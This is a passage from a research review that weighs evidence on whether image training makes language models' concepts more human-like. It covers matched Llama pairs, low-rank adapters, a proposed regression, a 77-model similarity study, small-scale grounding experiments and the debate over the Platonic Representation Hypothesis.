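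Image training probably cannot have caused these gains. Meta's announcement of the models, *Llama 3.2* (2024), says the company trained the image encoder and an adapter but left the language model's weights unchanged, so that developers could replace the old models with the new ones without losing any ability with text. The adapter consists of extra layers that let the language model use image features. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes placing one after every fourth layer of the language model. Without an image, these layers pass nothing on, so the same prompt should produce the same output as in the text-only model.

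Something else must therefore have differed, possibly instruction tuning. The appendix to *Grounded Concreteness* lists the models by family and size (8 and 11 billion parameters, 70 and 90 billion) but doesn't name the exact files. It says the models that answered the questions were not instruction-tuned. If the vision models had been tuned and the text-only models had not, the vision models would have had an advantage unrelated to images. Meta's documentation for the smaller vision model, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, lists separate base and instruction-tuned versions. But aaditya, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported that the two versions had identical scores, down to the decimals, on nine sets of medical questions. The user acknowledged that this could be a mistake, and the discussion ended without an explanation.

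When Qin and colleagues asked directly whether one thing is a kind of another, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 Vision were the only pair that clearly differed. The instruction-tuned versions did not. This is another clue, though not proof, that the base vision model contained language weights from a tuned model. Comparing the weights in the released files would settle the question.

The scores on the separate tests also suggest a problem with how the text-only models answered.

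| Test | Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 90B Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 35.3% | 71.9% | 54.0% | 74.5% |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 64.4% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 52.4% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 78.9% |
| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | 76.2% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 65.7% | 78.4% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
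| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 61.5% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 86.5% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.3% on PIQA, where guessing between the two answers to each question would give 50%. A model that only lacked physical knowledge would score about 50%, so Llama more likely gave answers in a form that the scoring did not accept, or favoured one option letter. Leaving PIQA out reduces the overall gain from 9.5 to 7.1 points for the smaller pair and from 6.7 to 5.4 for the larger. PIQA is about handling physical objects, so it may also account for some of the extra gain on concrete questions. In the larger pair, the gain was 13.6 points on Social IQA and 1.0 on CommonsenseQA, and it is hard to see why pictures would help most with social situations.

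The measure of concreteness has a flaw too. Roy and colleagues averaged human concreteness ratings of the words in each question. They gave unrated names the maximum score of 5 and unrated function words a score of 0. A question about how Sarah felt after an argument would count as more concrete because it contains "Sarah".

Roy and colleagues report three further differences between the models. Words of similar concreteness lay closer together in a two-dimensional map of the vision models' vectors. The vision models also concentrated their attention on fewer words when processing concrete words, and their concreteness ratings were closer to people's, particularly for concrete words. The ratings came from the instruction-tuned versions of the larger models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that, for the instruction-tuned vision models, Meta swapped in the weights of its instruction-tuned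 language model and kept them frozen while it trained the image encoder and the adapter. The researchers prompted the models for ratings from 1 to 7, but the human scale ends at 5, so the comparison also depends on how they matched the two scales. Because the language weights were frozen in both stages, none of these differences should come from images either.

These results weaken other claims based on matched pairs. Both Llama pairs were among the six in which Qin and colleagues found that the image-trained model scored higher on the scene questions. If image training could not have caused the gain in either pair, then something else can raise an image-trained model's score on that test, and may have done so in other pairs.

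### Whether the depth of retraining explains the pattern

Image training cannot change how a language model responds to text if the model's weights are frozen, but this does not necessarily mean that retraining more of the model allows more human-like responses.

Low-rank adapters lie between freezing the weights and retraining them all. They leave a matrix of weights *W* in place and add the product of two much thinner matrices to it:

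W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers, about 0.8% of that total. The product *BA* can still alter every weight in *W*, but only in a limited number of independent ways.

The reading study fits the expected pattern. DeepSeek-VL had moved furthest from its text-only base, and it had the largest gain in predicting eye movements from word vectors and the steepest increase with visual content. Qwen2-VL came second on all three measures, and Idefics2 came last. Among the pairs Qin and colleagues tested, the two with the largest gains on scene questions also had the least similar word vectors.

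However, the reading study has only one lightly adapted pair, and its model, Idefics2, also differs from the others in its underlying language model, developer and training data. More retraining also means that other parts of the training, including the extra text, can change the model more. A larger change in the weights is therefore evidence that training affected the model, but not that the images caused the change.

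Retraining all the weights doesn't guarantee an effect of visual content either. Wu and colleagues tested a smaller, fully retrained pair, Qwen2 1.5B and Qwen2-VL 2B. The image-trained model again predicted eye movements better, but its advantage on visual sentences was small and could have been due to chance. In Singh and colleagues' study, the fully trained Qwen2.5-VL was no better than Qwen2.5 at working out which shapes a written program would draw. Qwen3-VL's ratings of sensory properties were much less human-like than those of the text-only Qwen3. How much of a model is retrained seems to limit how far image training can change its response to text, while the data and the training objective determine how it changes.

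Wu and colleagues suggest separating these causes by controlling the training. Researchers could make three copies of one language model and train them for the same number of steps on the same text. One copy would get captions alone, another would get captions with the matching pictures, and the third would get captions with mismatched pictures. Researchers would then test all three on the same concepts, using only words. If the copy with matching pictures came closer to human judgments than the other two, mainly on visual properties, the pictures would be the cause. If all three improved equally, the captions or the extra training would explain the improvement.

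## Model size and text quantity against image training

Comparing matched pairs shows what image training adds to a particular language model, but not whether making the text-only model larger would have helped as much. Answering that question requires running the same test on many models that differ in size, amount of training text and whether they were trained on images.

### The contest as an equation

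A simple regression sets out what such a test has to estimate:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ log₁₀ T + β₃ I + β₄ V + β₅ (I × V) + error

A measures how closely a model's placement of one concept matches people's. N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. I is 1 for a model trained on images and 0 for a text-only model. V runs from 0 for a concept with no visual content to 1 for a fully visual one, and could come from the Lancaster vision ratings.

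Because of the logarithms, β₁ is the gain from making a model ten times larger, and β₂ is the gain from ten times as much text. β₄ is how much better or worse text-only models do on fully visual concepts than on non-visual ones. β₃ is the effect of image training on a concept with no visual content, and β₅ is the extra effect on a fully visual one, so the total effect on any concept is β₃ + β₅V. The grounding view predicts a clearly positive β₅. The text view predicts a β₅ close to zero, at least among large models, and positive β₁ and β₂.

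To see why V matters, suppose 20 of 100 concepts are fully visual and the other 80 are not visual, β₃ is −0.02 and β₅ is 0.12. Image training then improves the match by 0.10 on the visual concepts and worsens it by 0.02 on the rest. The average change is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.004, so a study that reported only the average would find almost no effect. Yet if β₁ is 0.05, a text-only model would have to be 100 times larger to gain as much on the visual concepts. A similar pattern appeared on a small scale in the matched-pair reading study, where two image-trained models did slightly better than their text-only counterparts on the most visual sentences and slightly worse on the least visual.

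No known study has fitted the whole equation to human similarity judgements. Studdiford and colleagues come closest. They give estimates for size, text and image training, but not for the terms that contain V.

### Seventy-seven open models

The researchers tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters on the names of 128 THINGS objects. A model's score is the Procrustes R² between the human space and the space built from the model's 35,000 similarity choices. The researchers first related each model feature to the score separately, then put all the features into one regression that also allowed for differences between model families.

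| Feature of the model | On its own | With the other features controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | t = 5.11 | β = 0.13 |
| Length of its word vectors | r = 0.54 | β = 0.048 |
| Longest text it can process | r = 0.35 | β = 0.042 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | No reliable effect |
| Number of training tokens | r = 0.33 | No reliable effect |
| Image training | t = 0.34, no reliable effect | β = −0.102 |

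Larger models and models trained on more text were more human-like, but neither feature made a reliable difference once the regression included the other features. Size may still matter, because larger models usually have longer word vectors, so the estimated effect of vector length may include part of the effect of size.

Image training made no difference when analyzed alone and lowered the score by about 0.10 after controls. With a standard error of 0.052, the effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding or removing a few models could move it across that threshold, and Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that they included few multimodal models.

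The individual scores show how much depends on those few. Google trained Gemma 3 on images and text at all the sizes below, while Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 learned from text alone.

| Model | Trained on | R² before instruction tuning | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Text | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Text | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Text | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Text | 0.363 | 0.492 |
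| Gemma 3 4B | Text and images | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text and images | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Text and images | 0.143 | 0.460 |

After tuning, all seven models score between 0.43 and 0.49, with no clear advantage for image training or size. Before tuning, the Gemma 3 models are near the bottom. The paper's tables do not show which models the researchers counted as multimodal, but if the Gemma 3 models were included, their low untuned scores could explain much of the negative coefficient. The closest comparison is between Phi-3.5-vision and the text-only Phi-3.5-mini, from which Microsoft built it. The vision model scored 0.400 and the text-only model 0.457, which agrees with the regression but is only one pair.

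Tuning changes the scores so much that they must partly reflect how well a model answers questions. Before tuning, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.104 and the older Qwen2 7B scored 0.294. Qwen2.5 probably answered the prompt badly, since its concept space is unlikely to have been much less human-like than its predecessor's. The scores also correlated at 0.68 with an instruction-following benchmark. Tuning may change concepts too, since objects from the same category moved closer together, but the judgements alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

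FastText's result supports the same conclusion. Its fixed word vectors scored notably high even though it is far smaller than any of the language models. It does not have to follow instructions, so it loses none of its knowledge in answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on general benchmarks, so greater ability does not keep raising this score. When Xu and colleagues used both FastText and Llama 3 70B to predict individual human choices, FastText did much worse. This suggests that Procrustes R² mainly measures whether a model gets the broad categories right. A model can do that without images, and better colour knowledge would barely raise its score.

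The human space was built from judgements of photographs, so image-trained models should have matched it better if their training had taught them what the objects usually look like. The lack of any gain therefore counts against a large effect. But a model may know an object's colour without using it unprompted. The evidence is also correlational. Developers who add images change other things as well, and the study could not control for the kind of text each model was trained on. Some of the recorded model features may also be wrong, because the list of models cites a 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B for gpt-oss-20b, a different and much newer model.

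Further analysis of the data could reveal more about visual concepts. For every model, the researchers measured how far each object was from its human position, and found that this distance was smaller for concrete objects and for typical members of a category. Adding each object's vision rating, and the interaction between that rating and image training, to the analysis would give an estimate of β₅.

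### Twelve models that turn words and pictures into vectors

A second comparison also seems to favour text-only models. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs contained the more similar items. The items were words or pictures of what the words name. The researchers compared these choices with those of 12 embedding models, which produce vectors for uses such as search. The seven text-only models matched people's choices in 57% to 69% of comparisons, and the five multimodal models, all CLIP or the similar SigLIP, did so in 52% to 57%.

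The two ranges come from different tests. The text-only figures cover only words, while the multimodal figures average results for words, pictures and mixtures of the two. Testing both kinds of model on words alone would widen the gap, because the multimodal models did worst on words. Some scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The multimodal models did best on pictures, at 59% to 64%.

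This is still weak evidence about image training. CLIP's text encoders learn from captions, whereas developers build text embedding models specifically to judge how similar two texts are, so the models differ in their text training as well as their image training. The word test had only 100 comparisons, so each multimodal model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

People also disagreed a great deal, perhaps because the researchers had paired the words at random, which led to hard questions such as whether bread and an ankle are more alike than a noise and a candle. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they agreed 53% of the time. Most of those comparisons probably mixed words and pictures, since each comparison between words had about nine judgements. If so, the disagreement would mainly limit the scores on a test that only the multimodal models took.

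### When text is scarce

Researchers can vary text and images independently if they train small models themselves. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained a six-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4,300 to 2.1 million captions (100,000 to 50 million tokens). Some models learned from the captions alone, and others from the captions and their pictures. A third group learned from pictures labelled with one word at a time, so these models never learned which words occur together.

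With little data, the models trained on pictures and single words matched people's ratings of how related two words are better than the models trained on captions alone. They were also better at predicting the features people list for things, such as that apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models had caught up or overtaken them. The models trained on pictures and single words did worse than the caption-only models on grammatical categories and on relations such as synonymy.

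Training on pictures with whole captions hardly improved on training on captions alone. With CLIP's training method, it was clearly worse than training on pictures with single words. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that information from neighbouring words can override what a model learns from pictures. This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, because when the earlier words already predict it well, the picture can remove little of the remaining error.

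Given these results, the equation needs another term, I × log₁₀ T, with a negative coefficient, because images help less as text grows. Llama 3 trained on about 300,000 times as much text as the largest of these models, so these results suggest that images would add little to it. But the test averaged over many kinds of words, so it could have missed a lasting gain on visual ones. The text-only models also trained on captions, which are unusually visual because they describe pictures. Models trained on ordinary prose might need much more text to catch up with those trained on images.

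An earlier paper, *Language with Vision* (2022), also found that visual grounding improved word vectors learned from small collections of text. Later work at the scale of a child's experience has mostly addressed other questions. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained text-only models on transcripts of speech heard by individual children aged 6 to 36 months, and found that the probabilities the models gave to words correlated with children's learning of those words. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained vision-language models on video from children's point of view and the accompanying speech, then tested whether they could pick the right picture from four, a test that text-only models cannot take. *Looking to Learn* (2025) reports competitive results for a small vision-language model under the limits of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models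 trained on little text, but the model's training data was poorly suited to two of the contest's benchmarks. The 2023 experiment therefore remains the more direct evidence on how the value of images changes with the amount of text.

### Whether larger text-only models grow more like vision models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason to expect images to matter less as models grow. It proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, a photograph and a sentence are both shadows of the same event, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the event's structure.

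Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. Under certain conditions, the best such network represents observations as vectors, and the dot product of any two vectors equals the pointwise mutual information of the two observations plus a constant. Abdou and colleagues computed pointwise mutual information for colour words.

Suppose every event produces exactly one distinct picture and one distinct sentence. The pictures of two events then occur together as often as the sentences about them, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities between events. Huh and colleagues tested this idea with colour by counting which colours occur near one another in small photographs. The resulting layout of colours resembled both CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception, and the layout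 from language models.

The researchers acknowledge that real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. They ask how an image could convey a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech", and whether language can describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They therefore expect two models to match only as far as their inputs share information. For a text-only model, that match would exclude the shades and textures that writers leave out.

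The main evidence comes from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. Huh and colleagues measured how much each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model overlapped with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, a method Wang, Isola and Cheung later used with Qwen3. The overlap was larger for language models that were better at predicting text, and for longer captions. The highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match and chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of training on both images and text could be that a model needs less data to reach the same representation. The low-data experiment fits that suggestion.

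He and colleagues found that when people preferred one picture over another for a caption, the preferred picture's vector matched the language model's vector for the caption more closely.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can inflate such scores. Some measures give higher values to models with longer vectors even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data nearly always stayed below. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, a measure that compares the overall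 pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each space with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with ability after the correction. To test distances, they weighted each shared link by

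w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two spaces. The trend flattened as τ became smaller, but small values are very demanding. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. Comparisons with people usually use rank correlations, so disagreement at that level matters little here.

Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes part of the convergence to shared architecture. The figure for random weights may be inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe.

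Philosophers have questioned what convergence between models would mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not by itself show that two models represent the same thing. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that the structure is shared but deny that this reveals a deeper level of reality. The shared structure could instead come from the algorithms, human brains or conditions on Earth. A human origin would not weaken a comparison between models and people.

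The challenge most relevant to sensory knowledge is that language and vision models agree on broad groupings but much less on which items within them are most alike. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in language and vision models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap held up far better between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models. When they instead set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, the overlap between language and vision models stayed stable as the collection grew.

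Better language models did not close the gap with vision models. When the test used a million pictures and compared the ten nearest neighbours, stronger language models no longer matched vision models more closely than weaker ones did. In the original small test, recent language models matched vision models less closely than the earlier trend predicted from their reasoning and knowledge benchmark scores. Captions of 100 to 250 words brought the two kinds of model closer, but longer captions did not help further.

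The gap in fine detail is only partial. Within single categories of photographs, language models matched a vision model 77–85% as well as vision models matched one another. A text-only model that disagrees with a vision model about cars may also be closer to people than the vision model is. In one of Koepke and colleagues' illustrations, the vision model pairs a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model pairs it with a car of the same make and model.
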